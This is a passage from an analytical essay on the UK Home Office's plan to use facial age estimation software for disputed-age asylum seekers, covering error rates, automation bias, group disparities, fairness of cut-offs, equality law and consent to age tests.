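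None of these percentages gives the share of minors whom officers class as adults, which is the figure needed for a comparison with software. The Home Office statistics do allow a minimum. Officials assessed 3,720 people for the first time in those six months and did not class 1,835 of them as adults. Even if all 1,835 were minors, the 326 would be 15% of the minors assessed:

326 ÷ (326 + 1,835) = 15%

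A share of 15% is high for a test that is supposed to catch only people who are obviously adult. The figure depends on the social workers being right, and it covers only young people whose age officials doubted. It would be higher if some of the 1,835 were adults or more of the 1,885 were children.

The Home Office could get a much better figure for the share of people it wrongly classes as adults by sending a random sample of those it classes as adults to social workers, whether or not they ask for an assessment. A sample of 200 would show the share social workers judge to be minors to within about six percentage points.

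Bolt's inspectors also watched officers at work in Dover. His findings, quoted in EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, were that some interviews were sensitive and some decisions well reasoned, but some officers were adversarial or relied on generic physical features. None of the officers specialized in age. The Home Office had maintained that nobody can check the quality of an initial decision because it is an opinion, which Bolt called "obtuse and vexing". He also wanted the department's critics to accept that some migrants lie about their age, and that making no attempt to check would encourage more to do so. The Home Office accepted all eight of his recommendations.

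Mistakes have continued since. Under an agreement with France, the UK detains some people who cross the Channel and sends them back. Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme* reports that officials recorded 304 age disputes in the scheme between August 2025 and May 2026, and eventually recognized 94 of those people as children. Government policy limits the detention of unaccompanied children to 24 hours. In two cases that independent monitors followed, the age assessment took at least 40 days from arrival at the removal centre.

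### From X-rays to faces

The Home Office first planned to use X-rays and MRI scans to assess age. Regulations allowing this took effect in January 2024, and a scientific committee, AESAC, had been advising on these methods since 2021. On 22 July 2025 the minister for border security and asylum, Angela Eagle, announced that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective option. The department has since dropped the X-rays and MRI scans.

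The government had disbanded AESAC days before the announcement. Two former members told Lighthouse Reports, for *Asylum by Algorithm*, that nobody had consulted them about the new plan. One was Tim Cole, the statistician whose calculations helped to discredit the Australian wrist X-rays. He suspects that the government closed the committee because its members would have been "quite damning", though he says the reason officials gave was that the committee's expertise was too specialized to apply to faces. Cole replied, as reported in EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, that the software interprets biological changes in appearance, and the members' background was in biological growth and ageing. He is right, and the likelihood ratio the committee had recommended for scans would work for faces too.

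Eagle hoped to bring the software fully into the system during 2026. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reported that a £1.3 million tender closed in October 2025. The contract that followed was much smaller, at £322,000 over three years from 1 June 2026. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reported that the Home Office awarded it in May 2026 to Akhter Computers, a British IT supplier, with Cognitec providing the biometric software. By then the timetable had slipped. The Home Office is testing the software throughout 2026 and plans to use it at the border in 2027, a date Jha also gave in November 2026.

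The Home Office has not published the challenge age it will use or explained what officers should do if they disagree with an estimate. In October 2026, the home secretary was still withholding her department's impact assessments. *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page by Foxglove, a group that challenges governments over technology, urged supporters to press her to release them.

### The Home Office's case

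The department's most practical arguments for face estimates are speed, cost and the absence of radiation. The contract averages about £107,000 a year, or less than £20 for each of the roughly 5,800 initial decisions officers make annually, excluding cameras, training and the officers' time. The Helen Bamber Foundation opposes the face software but welcomed the end of the X-ray plan.

The Home Office's more important argument is that officers need a way to test their judgement, which the software would provide by giving them an estimate "with known limits to its accuracy". Officers will always make the decision, and won't use the software on anyone they are satisfied is a child.

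The software misclassifies many 16-year-olds, but that alone is not a sufficient reason to reject it, because the officers' record is poor. Pairs of officers also misclassify some teenagers, and their error rate is not published. Software could also help in a case that gets little attention, where some children claim to be adults so that officials won't separate them from their friends. A low estimate might prompt an officer to look again.

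A leaked Home Office report showed that the limits of the software's accuracy are not known for people who have just got off a small boat. According to the department's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026), 83% of the unaccompanied children who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026 were 16 or 17, the ages at which the software is least useful to officers as a second opinion.

The government has also given two accounts of what the software is for. The official guide stresses protecting children. Alex Norris, who succeeded Eagle as minister, said it would ensure that people who "game the system" are identified, detained and removed. These aims require different rules. Officers would protect children by treating a low estimate as a reason to doubt that someone is an adult. To catch adults, they would treat a high estimate as a reason to reject a claim to be a child, so a 16-year-old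 whose age the software overestimates can end up being treated as an adult.

### What the critics want

The critics disagree about whether any use of the software would be acceptable. The British Association of Social Workers says that assessing age is complex work for social workers, with no room for AI shortcuts (Winson, *Home Office unveils plans to implement Facial Age Estimation technology at border*). That is a good argument against replacing social workers' assessments, which the Home Office says it won't do. It is a weaker argument against the actual plan, because the first decision about age is already a shortcut and social workers don't make it.

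Human Rights Watch wants the government to drop the plan, and in June 2026 it joined 62 other organizations in an open letter, which it published as *UK* (2026). The signatories argue that hunger, salt water, sleeplessness and trauma age young refugees' faces, so the software could be accurate only if its developers had trained it on photographs of such children, which they see no lawful way to obtain. That last claim is a little too strong, because developers could ask adult refugees for old photographs of themselves with known dates, though they would struggle to get enough. The signatories also wanted to know how officers would take the estimates into account, which the guide doesn't explain.

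Human Rights Watch adds in *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* that trials tend to become permanent and advice tends to come to be treated as authoritative. Its example is the Metropolitan Police, whose trial of facial recognition grew into widespread use over a decade.

It also fears that other governments will copy the UK. None appears to use face estimates in this way yet. Lighthouse Reports found the closest thing to a similar plan, a European Parliament briefing from July 2025 that raised the possibility of using AI to assess asylum applicants' ages. The briefing is not binding, but other European governments will be able to see how the British trial goes.

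The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that software might help with initial decisions, on conditions including independent validation, published tests and an assessment of the effect on children's rights. It says an estimate should never be "the sole or determinative basis" for deciding that someone is an adult. That condition protects children less than it seems to, because an officer who was 60% sure that a boy was an adult, and became 90% sure after seeing an estimate of 23, could truthfully say that the estimate was only one factor.

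Jha's objection would still apply even if the software were much better. The estimate would come before the young person has seen a social worker, and usually before he has a lawyer, at the point that determines which system he enters. Officers at the border would have only a first impression to check a mistaken estimate against, whereas a full assessment would have weeks of interviews and records.

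### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

Human Rights Watch and the consortium both warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. They cite it as a known danger but have not tested it on immigration officers. The closest experiments test face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed participants pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different", as if a passport gate had made the decision. Most of the labels were right, but participants made more mistakes when a label was wrong.

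In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Seeing a prior decision moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. It changed how much similarity the volunteers needed to see before calling two faces a match. They had not stopped looking at the faces, because they could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before. It made no difference whether they believed the decision came from a computer or a person.

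That last result suggests the problem isn't specific to computers, as does a Dutch study. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, that found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. "Automation bias" may therefore be the wrong name for the danger at Dover. An officer could be swayed by the program for the same reason he would be swayed by a confident colleague, which is presumably why the current rules require two officers to judge independently.

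*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) offers the Home Office some reassurance. Across five experiments, people who saw the decisions of a system that was more than 90% accurate did better than people working alone, but worse than the system would have done by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that most people find easy.

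Age estimation near 18 is harder for the officer. The system in those experiments was nearly always right, so relying on it helped. Relying as heavily on a program that puts a large share of 16- and 17-year-olds over 18 would help much less. People's own estimates of age are also easily swayed. Clifford, Watson and White (2018) found in *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* that people's estimates drifted towards the age of the face they had seen just before.

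An officer can spot a bad photograph and take another. But if hardship has made a boy of 16 look 26, his appearance will distort both the officer's judgment and the program's estimate, so the estimate will seem to confirm what the officer already thought.

### Two officers, one estimate

The present rule protects children partly because two officers have to make the same mistake. If both see the same face estimate, it can sway them in the same direction. The following example uses invented numbers and treats the two officers' errors as otherwise unrelated.

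Suppose two officers, each working alone, would each misjudge 20% of 17-year-olds as significantly over 18. Both would make this mistake for 4% of 17-year-olds (20% × 20%). Now suppose they get software that gives a high age estimate for 30% of 17-year-olds and a low one for the rest. A high estimate doubles each officer's error rate to 40%, and a low one halves it to 10%.

| | Estimate high (30% of 17-year-olds) | Estimate low (70%) | All 17-year-olds |
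|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, no software | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One officer, with software | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Both officers, no software | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Both officers, with software | 16% | 1% | 5.5% |

Each officer has become slightly more accurate with 17-year-olds, yet the pair now class over a third more of them as adults. A trial that tested officers one at a time would have shown an improvement. In reality, two officers looking at the same face already share some mistakes, so the 4% is too low, but giving them the same estimate adds another source of shared mistakes.

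The Home Office could avoid this by having both officers record their judgements before either sees an estimate, and by letting the estimate change the outcome only from adult to doubtful. If both officers say "adult" but the estimate falls below the challenge age, the person would go to the local authority as a doubtful case. If either officer is unsure, the person would go there however high the estimate is. Victoria Legal Aid proposed the same one-way rule for wrist X-rays in Australia.

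Software used in this way could not directly put a child in an adult centre, but it might do so indirectly if officers took less care because they expected it to catch their mistakes. It would also lead to more adults being sent to local authorities, and it would not expose false claims that officers had believed. A minister who had promised to catch adults posing as children would find these results hard to accept.

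### What a trial has to compare

A test of the software alone, like NIST's or the leaked one, can't answer the question in this section's title. A useful trial would compare three ways of deciding on the same people:

- two officers without software, as now;
- the software alone, with a challenge age fixed in advance;
- two officers with the software, under the rule they would actually follow.

The first shows whether the software improves on current practice. The second is needed because the face-matching experiments found that people can make a good system worse. If the software alone did better than the officers who used it, that would show the officers weren't catching its errors, but it would not justify letting the software decide. For each method, the trial should report the share of minors classed as adults, the share of adults classed as minors, and the number of people sent to local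 authorities.

The hardest part of testing whether officers would catch errors is knowing the true ages. One solution is to film short interviews with young people who have reliable documents and are from the countries most asylum seekers come from, then show officers each film with the software's age estimate. Researchers could replace some estimates with false ones, which nobody should do with real arrivals, and count how often officers noticed. If officers class 10% of minors as adults without software, reliably showing that software cuts this to 5% would take about 435 minors assessed with software and a different 435 assessed without it.

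Tests on films don't reproduce the queues, the cold or the tiredness at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The Home Office should therefore also run the software on real arrivals for some months, without showing anyone the results, so that the estimates can't affect decisions. It should send a random sample of the people officers class as adults to social workers who haven't seen the estimates either. It would then learn which of the officers' mistakes the software would have flagged.

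In its May 2026 guide, the department describes testing algorithms on images of people of different ethnicities and sexes, and promises further trials of how the technology performs for initial age decisions. The guide doesn't mention testing how officers respond to an estimate. The department would need to repeat even a good trial after launch, because officers who are sceptical at first may stop checking the estimates once they have matched their own judgements a few hundred times.

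## Are the errors larger for some groups of people?

Software that estimates age from faces makes larger errors for some groups than for others, and does especially badly with young people from sub-Saharan Africa. Lighthouse Reports notes that they were the largest group among asylum seekers whose ages were questioned in the UK in 2025. Europeans, whose ages the software tends to estimate best, made up less than 2% of those asylum seekers. There is less evidence on bones and teeth, and researchers disagree about how much ancestry matters.

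### Group differences in face estimates

In the leaked Home Office test, the best program's average error was twice as large for males from sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups. Its average error for girls under 18 from the region was 4.6 years. If errors of that size followed a bell curve centred on zero, the program would class about 24% of girls who had just turned 14 as adults, compared with 10% if the average error were 2.5 years. The real share was probably higher, because the program tended to overestimate minors' ages.

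Lighthouse Reports found a similar pattern in NIST's results for the software that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but less than a quarter of Eastern European ones. The difference between the sexes was less consistent. In the border photographs, the software classed 16-year-old boys as adults more often than girls, and in the immigration office photographs the reverse was true. So girls don't always face the greater risk of being classed as adults, even though the Home Office guide says that error rates are almost always higher for female faces.

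NIST groups people by region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and does not try to measure skin tone from photographs. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom earlier versions of several programs estimated to be 25 or older. Hanaoka and colleagues reported these figures in August 2025. All the photographs come from immigration offices.

| Program | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Africa | Boys, Eastern Europe | Girls, East Africa | Girls, Eastern Europe |
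|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 4% | 0.6% | 0% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Idemia | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Regula | 3% | 0.3% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Yoti | 4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 11% | 5% |
| Dermalog | 5% | 7% | 6% | 11% | 31% |
| Neurotechnology, older version | 84% | 76% | 6% | 39% | 12% |
| Neurotechnology, newer version | 10% | 12% | 6% | 8% | 14% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of a few percentage points, so the small differences between groups of boys mean little. The differences between groups of girls are clearer. Cognitec's program made this very large error for about one in twelve East African girls, but for fewer than one in a hundred Eastern European girls.

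Cognitec has since reduced its average error for East African females, according to Biometric Update's report on the May 2026 results. But Lighthouse Reports analysed the April 2026 version and found that the gap between West Africans and Eastern Europeans was still wide.

### What causes the differences?

The Home Office guide attributes bias to training data. According to a 2026 government study cited by POST, the main barrier to fairer software is the shortage of high-quality, representative data, which the market is unlikely to fix on its own. The guide's explanation is plausible because if most of the West African faces in a program's training photographs belong to adults, the program will tend to overestimate the ages of West African teenagers.

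NIST doesn't see the training photographs, so it can't test this directly, but its results offer indirect evidence. Neurotechnology's older program estimated that 84% of 17-year-old West African boys were 25 or older, while its newer one made that error for 10%. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, so the improvement must have come from the software. Dermalog's program made far more of these errors with Eastern European girls than with East African girls, while Cognitec's showed the opposite pattern. Developers can therefore change the size and even the direction of a gap, although the results don't show whether they did so with new training data or some other change.

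Cognitec emphasized image quality as a cause in a statement to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. NIST has partly tested this by comparing different photographs of the same people, and most programs did worse on those taken at the border. NIST has not worked out how much of the error comes from blur, lighting or head angle. A webcam pointed towards a bright window could plausibly lose more detail in a dark face than in a pale one. But the gaps in the table come from office photographs with dedicated lighting, so poor photographs can't be the whole explanation.

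Researchers could test whether lighting contributes to the gap in errors between groups by photographing teenagers from several regions on the same day, under the same set of lights, from good to bad. If the gap grew as the light got worse, lighting would be part of the cause. Comparing different sets of photographs can't show this, because the people in them differ too. In its 2014 report, NIST could not explain why programs overestimated ages in poor webcam photographs, but suggested that differences in who was photographed might have contributed.

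Hardship is the least tested explanation, because the Home Office couldn't separate its effects from those of poor photographs. The Human Rights Watch letter lists hunger and trauma, and the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, quoted by EIN, adds illness and chronic stress. Hardship could affect any group, but it would widen the gap between regions if young people from some regions had harder journeys.

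Part of the measured gap could also come from wrong records. If some 19-year-olds from countries with poor birth registration are recorded as 17, a program that correctly estimates their age will appear to be off by two years. Wrong birth dates can't explain why two versions of the same company's program gave such different results, but they could explain part of a smaller gap.

### Ancestry, poverty and illness in bones and teeth

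Hardship may make a face look older, but it usually makes bones look younger, because poor nutrition and long illness slow the development of the skeleton. A growth plate that has closed in a well-fed boy of 18 may still be open in one who went hungry for years. Very early puberty makes bones look older, and obesity often does too. Diet affects teeth less than it affects bones.

Researchers disagree about whether ancestry also matters. Andreas Schmeling and other German forensic doctors argue that it has little effect on bones at the relevant ages, and that most differences between populations come from living standards. If they are right, a reference sample of well-off Europeans is fairly safe to use for poorer teenagers, because it will tend to underestimate their ages. But studies of children in Los Angeles found that, in their early teens, Asian and Hispanic children had more mature hand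 bones than white and Black children of the same age. An American or European atlas could therefore overestimate the ages of some Asian and Hispanic teenagers.

Even a modest difference in when groups mature matters near 18. On the curve Tim Cole fitted for the Australian cases, 33% of boys aged exactly 17 have a fully developed wrist. If boys in some population matured a year later, with the same spread, the share would fall to 12%, and if they matured a year earlier, it would rise to 61%. With later maturation, fewer minors would be mistaken for adults, but more adults would be mistaken for minors, because the share of 19-year-olds whose wrists are still developing would rise from 16% to 39%.

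Researchers agree more widely that the timing of wisdom tooth development varies with ancestry. German researchers found that black South Africans reached some stages a year or two earlier than Germans, while Japanese people reached them a year or two later. A dentist who used German figures for a black South African boy at one of those stages would probably overestimate his age.

For many nationalities, nobody has good figures on the accuracy of age estimates from either bones or teeth. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of hand X-rays, 13 of them European, and warn that the methods may perform very differently in a new population. They found no consistent difference in accuracy between the sexes. One study found the Greulich and Pyle atlas more accurate for girls, with an average error of 1.39 years against 1.88 for boys, and another found it more accurate for boys.

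Comparing young people of similar ancestry who grew up in different places could help separate the effects of ancestry from those of living conditions. If Eritrean teenagers raised in Stockholm matured at the same ages as their Swedish classmates, and earlier than teenagers raised in Eritrea, living conditions would be the likelier cause of the difference. Researchers would need reliable birth dates for all three groups, and these are hardest to get in Eritrea.

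### Why a higher challenge age widens the ratio

Raising the challenge age reduces the number of minors classed as adults in every group, but the reduction is proportionally larger for some groups than others. Lighthouse Reports found that with a challenge age of 18, West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be classed as adults by Cognitec's software. With a challenge age of 24, they were more than ten times as likely.

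An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program estimates the ages of two groups, each of 1,000 people aged 16. Its estimates average 18.25 years in group A and 16.25 in group B, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

| Challenge age | Group A classed as adults | Group B classed as adults | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 540 | 242 | 298 | 2.2 |
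| 20 | 242 | 67 | 175 | 3.6 |
| 22 | 67 | 11 | 56 | 6.2 |
| 24 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Raising the cut-off reduces the number of children in group A classed as adults from 540 to 11, but the ratio of group A's errors to group B's rises from 2.2 to 11. A bell curve drops proportionally faster the further it is from its average. Each higher cut-off is further from group B's average than from group A's, so it removes a larger share of B's errors.

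A child in group A is better off with the higher cut-off, so the rising ratio is a poor reason to keep the cut-off low. The ratio does show that nearly all the remaining errors affect group A. Ratios also become unreliable when errors are rare. In NIST's 2025 results, Cognitec's program classified 4% of 17-year-old West African boys as 25 or older and none of the Eastern European boys, so the ratio can't be calculated.

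### Three ways to be fair

A government that wants to use the software fairly could aim for the same cut-off for everyone, the same error rates for every group, or the fewest children harmed. These aims can conflict. The next table uses the same invented groups and adds 1,000 people aged 22 to each, assuming that the program overestimates their ages by as much as it overestimates those of the 16-year-olds.

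| Cut-offs | 16-year-olds classed as adults, A | 16-year-olds classed as adults, B | 22-year-olds classed as minors, A | 22-year-olds classed as minors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for both | 242 | 67 | 45 | 184 |
| 22 for A, 20 for B | 67 | 67 | 184 | 184 |
| 20 for A, 18 for B | 242 | 242 | 45 | 45 |
| 22 for both | 67 | 11 | 184 | 460 |

Equal error rates are not enough to protect children. With a cut-off of 20 for both groups, children in group A are over three times as likely as those in group B to be classed as adults. The government could equalize the rates by raising A's cut-off to 22, which would protect 175 more children in A, or by lowering B's to 18, which would class 175 more children in B as adults without protecting anyone in A. In NIST's test of 17-year-old boys, the program from the Chinese company Hangzhou AIlu had some of the most equal results across regions, but it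 estimated that between 34% and 68% of the boys in every region were 25 or older.

A cut-off of 22 for both groups classes the fewest minors as adults, 78. Compared with using 22 for A and 20 for B, it makes no difference to A and classes 56 fewer of B's children as adults. But it also classes 276 more of B's 22-year-olds as minors, and some of them could endanger children in the homes where they are placed. Which rule harms the fewest children therefore depends on how closely staff supervise those homes, as well as on the software.

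An "adult" result can be more reliable for some groups than others even when the error rates are equal, because its reliability also depends on the share of people tested who are adults, which may differ between countries.

A reasonable compromise is to set a maximum share of minors who may be classed as adults, and choose a single cut-off that keeps every group below that maximum. This protects the children the software most often misclassifies as adults without weakening protection for others. If the cut-off must be so high that it classes most young adults as minors, the government should look for a better program or not use one.

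### Would separate cut-offs work?

Forensic doctors already use different figures for males and females because girls' bones mature earlier. Setting a higher challenge age for people whose ages the software overestimates would, in principle, be a similar correction. It would work well in the invented example, where the program's only error is that it overestimates ages in group A by two years more than in group B.

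Real gaps between groups may be harder to correct. Suppose instead that the program is right on average for two groups, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 years in one and 5 years in the other. To class no more than about 7% of 16-year-olds as adults, the program would need a cut-off of about 19.75 years for the first group and 23.5 for the second. It would then class 18% of the first group's 22-year-olds as minors, but 62% of the second's. Here, separate cut-offs that equalize the risk to children also make the error rates for adults much more unequal.

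Officers would also have to decide which group someone belongs to. A young person without papers may be unable to prove her nationality or her age, and some people would have reason to claim the nationality with the higher cut-off. Grouping people by broad region would also hide differences, as the figures for East and West African boys suggest. Sex is usually easier to establish, but a correction based on Cognitec's results for good office photographs would raise the cut-off for girls, while the results for border photographs suggest that boys need the higher one. The Home Office would have to measure the gaps between groups again with its own cameras, and again whenever the company updated the program.

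### Are the officers any fairer?

There are signs that officers may be biased too, as supporters of the software can point out. HIAS+JCORE (2026), a Jewish charity that works on refugee rights and racial justice, describes reports on young people's ages that treated a "strong jawbone", facial hair or a confident manner as proof of adulthood. These traits vary between families and populations, so officers who rely on them could overestimate the ages of some groups more than others. The charity still opposes using software to estimate age from faces because it expects this to entrench discrimination.

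HIAS+JCORE's *Age assessment briefing* (2026) says the chief inspector heard complaints that staff still lacked training in how ageing differs between cultures and how trauma affects it. When inspectors visited in November 2024, many staff on duty had no specialist training in age assessment.

None of this measures how much officers' errors differ between groups. Officials initially classed 326 children as adults in the second half of 2025, and the Home Office could start by breaking that figure down by nationality and sex. But children from communities with more access to lawyers are more likely to get a second assessment, so the breakdown would overstate the errors for their nationalities compared with others.

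The random checks by social workers and the filmed interviews described earlier would both avoid this problem. If officers class 10% of minors from one region as adults and 20% from another, testing about 200 minors from each region would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The software should estimate the same people's ages, so that researchers can compare the difference in its error rates between regions with the difference in the officers' error rates.

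Even biased software could make decisions more equal if officers' errors differ more between groups than the software's do. But if officers and software both overestimate the ages of the same group, the software could reinforce the officers' mistakes and leave that group's children worse off, even if its average error is smaller than the officers'.

### What the Equality Act requires

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

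A single cut-off that makes West African children twice as likely to be classed as adults could be indirect discrimination. POST says only that the Act "may also apply" if the software works less well for some groups. The Home Office could argue that protecting children and controlling the border are legitimate aims. A court would then have to decide whether the department's use of the software was proportionate. That should depend partly on whether a fairer program, a higher challenge age or a different rule for officers would have served those aims nearly as well.

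Separate cut-offs risk direct discrimination. Suppose the challenge age is 22 for West Africans and 20 for Eastern Europeans, and the program estimates that a boy from each region is 21. Officers would treat the West African boy as a possible minor and the Eastern European boy as an adult because of where they come from. The Act does not normally allow an organization to justify direct race discrimination. Immigration officials may treat people differently by nationality or ethnic origin if a minister or legislation authorizes it, but this exception doesn't cover skin colour or sex.

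The public sector equality duty also requires public authorities, including the Home Office, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims, before they act. Parts of the duty are narrower for immigration work, but this part still applies. The department must look into the risk of discrimination properly, but the duty does not by itself guarantee equal results.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached the duty by trying out live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. The police could not rely on the supplier's assurances or its wish to keep details of the software secret. So the Home Office can't meet its duty just by repeating, as its guide does, that suppliers take bias seriously and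 train their software on a broad range of people.

The department's leaked test looked for differences between groups and found them. We don't know what it decided to do about them, because it has not released the impact assessments that Foxglove is campaigning for. The Home Office (2025) did publish an equality impact assessment for Immigration Enforcement's use of live facial recognition, and updated it in February 2026. A similar document for facial age estimates could give, by region and sex, the share of minors classed as adults at the cut-off officers will use. It could also explain why the department rejected the alternatives.

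## Can a person freely agree to an age test, or refuse one?

Doctors normally need a patient's consent for an X-ray or scan, and a patient who refuses loses only the benefit of the examination. A person whose age is disputed may be too young to consent or may not understand the request, and she risks being placed in an adult centre if she refuses. An official can also run her photograph through age-estimation software without asking her.

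### What valid consent requires

Consent to a medical procedure is valid if the person understands what she is agreeing to, is capable of deciding, and decides freely. *Ethical aspects of medical age assessment in the asylum process* (Malmqvist, Furberg and Sandman, 2017) applies these conditions to asylum seekers in an analysis commissioned by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare.

To understand an age test, a young person needs to know what will happen, how often the test is wrong for people near her age, who will see the result and what follows if she refuses. She may have to learn all this through an interpreter, from people she has just met. Malmqvist and colleagues see no reason in principle why she couldn't, since anyone who has travelled alone to Sweden has shown considerable independence. Travelling alone does show independence, but it doesn't teach someone what a margin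 of error is. Malmqvist and colleagues also worry that migration officials may not understand margins of error, and recommend training them.

Fear or trauma can leave a person of any age unable to decide whether to agree to an age test. The *Practical Guide on Age Assessment* (2025) from the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, gives the example of an applicant who says they are 17 and a half, has no papers and is in severe distress after apparent sexual abuse. In the example, the authority drops the assessment and accepts the stated age.

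Freedom from pressure is the hardest condition for consent to meet. Under the Swedish rules that Malmqvist and colleagues examined, applicants had to support their stated age with evidence, and for many a medical test was the only evidence available. The researchers compare this with sick pay, which Swedes can get only if they let doctors share information with the authorities. They accept that an asylum seeker has more to lose, and they leave open whether her consent is voluntary.

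Philosophers often distinguish threats from offers by asking whether refusing would leave someone worse off than she is entitled to be. An official who says "take the test or we will treat you as an adult" doesn't know whether this is a threat, because he doesn't know the person's age. It is a threat to a girl of 17, who is already entitled to a child's protection. It is closer to an offer for a woman of 22, because the test gives her a chance of protection she has no right to.

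In the Swedish analysis, the applicant asks for the test herself and decides whether to hand over the result, which is meant to reduce the pressure on her. But a caseworker who knows that applicants can hold back bad results will probably assume that a missing result was a bad one. And in the mass testing that began in 2017, the forensic board sent its statements to the Migration Agency.

### When capacity depends on the disputed age

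The law usually presumes that an adult can make her own medical decisions, while a child may need a parent or guardian to decide with or for her. An official who wants to test someone's age therefore can't be sure whose consent he needs until he has the result.

Suppose the young woman who arrived by boat signs a consent form on her own. Her signature was probably enough if the X-ray suggests that she is 22, but if it suggests that she is 16, the hospital may have X-rayed a child without valid consent. Asking for a guardian's consent as well avoids this problem, and does little harm if she turns out to be an adult. EU law now requires the consent of both. Poland told the European Migration Network that its law requires the consent of the applicant or her legal representative, so either might have been enough there.

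Capacity to consent can depend on more than age. In Sweden, teenagers make more of their own healthcare decisions as they mature, and in England a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands it well enough. A doctor can judge whether a girl understands what an X-ray involves without knowing if she is 15 or 19. But she can still be pressured into agreeing, which is one reason to involve a guardian even when she is clearly capable of deciding.

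A guardian can also refuse a test that the young person wants. EUAA describes the consequences of refusal without distinguishing a guardian's refusal from the applicant's own, so an applicant could be presumed to be an adult because her guardian objected. Officials should at least record who refused and why.

### F.B. v. Belgium

In August 2019 a young woman from Guinea, known as F.B., applied for asylum in Belgium. She said she was 16 and had fled a forced marriage, and gave a copy of her birth certificate. The official who interviewed her that day doubted her age, citing her long journey and lack of original identity papers. Belgian law required an immediate medical test, and two weeks later a driver took her to a university hospital for X-rays of her hand, wrist and collarbone and a dental scan.

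The hospital put her age at 21.7 years, with a standard deviation of two years. An officer trained to work with minors interviewed her about her family and schooling only after that. He noted that he couldn't tell from her appearance whether she was a minor. In September the Guardianship Service, which looks after unaccompanied minors, ended her support.

In the European Court of Human Rights case *Affaire F.B. c. Belgique* (2025), the applicant said nobody had told her she could refuse the age test, and she had thought it was a compulsory step towards getting a place to live. The government replied that she had received a leaflet and raised no objection, and that even the driver could have stopped the process if she had objected. According to the court, the leaflet invited her to give her opinion of the test but didn't mention that the test needed her consent. An official had marked on a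 form that she didn't object, and she didn't have to sign the form.

The leaflet also promised that the service would always use the lowest margin of error. In practice, the service subtracted one standard deviation, which gave 19.7 years. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, about 16% of people with her result would be younger than that, and about 3% would be under 18. A teenager who read the leaflet could easily have thought the lowest figure was the youngest she could be.

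In March 2025 the court ruled unanimously that Belgium had violated her right to respect for private life. It held that free and informed consent matters just as much when a medical examination has no medical purpose, and even more when the person has no guardian or lawyer. It also held that tests this invasive should be a last resort. An earlier interview might have settled the doubt about her age, or at least made sure she knew her rights. The court awarded her €5,000.

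The judges did not decide whether she had been a minor, and there was evidence on both sides. German officials had earlier registered her with a date of birth that made her 18 when she reached Belgium. She said they had put her in an adult centre because she was travelling with an adult. The judges also left open whether bone tests are reliable. Desmet, Derluyn and Lembrechts (2025), in *A mixed assessment on age assessment*, criticize the court for avoiding that question, because they think scientists and human rights bodies largely agree that the tests are unreliable. Their university centres had intervened in the case to argue against the Belgian procedure, so they are not neutral.

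The court's caution limits what the ruling can achieve. A state could add a proper consent form and hold an interview first, then use the same X-rays with the same error rates. Belgium has made some of these changes. Smolders (2026), in *Communication from an NGO (Human Rights Centre at Ghent University)*, reports that the country now has a consent form, which says that if someone refuses the test, officials will base their decision on the other available information. A Guardianship Service officer also attends the first interview. But when Smolders wrote in December 2025, the law still called for an immediate medical test.

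### What refusal costs in the EU and the UK

The EU asylum rules that took effect in June 2026 make medical age examinations a last resort. Officials cannot reject an asylum claim just because the applicant refuses an examination, but they may then presume that the applicant is an adult unless other evidence points the other way (a "rebuttable presumption").

If the interviews and documents leave real doubt about whether the young woman is 17 or 19, and officials stop there, they must treat her as a minor because the rules give her the benefit of the doubt. But if they ask for an X-ray and she refuses, they may presume that she is an adult, even though her refusal is the only new information they have.

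A refusal can be evidence of age, but its strength depends on how often minors refuse compared with adults. Suppose that in a group of 500 minors and 500 adults, 5% of the minors and 20% of the adults refuse. Then 25 minors and 100 adults refuse, so a person who refuses has an 80% chance of being an adult, up from 50%. If lawyers start advising all their clients to refuse because the test is unreliable, minors and adults might refuse equally often, and a refusal would no longer be evidence of age. The EUAA tells officials to ask for the person's reasons, which may include past abuse or fear of the machine.

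Under Britain's Nationality and Borders Act 2022, a scientific test in a full age assessment requires the person's consent or, if she lacks capacity, that of a parent, guardian or other authorized person. If she refuses without reasonable grounds, the assessors must count the refusal against her credibility. A 2023 Act would have let ministers treat such a person as an adult, but Parliament repealed that power in 2025.

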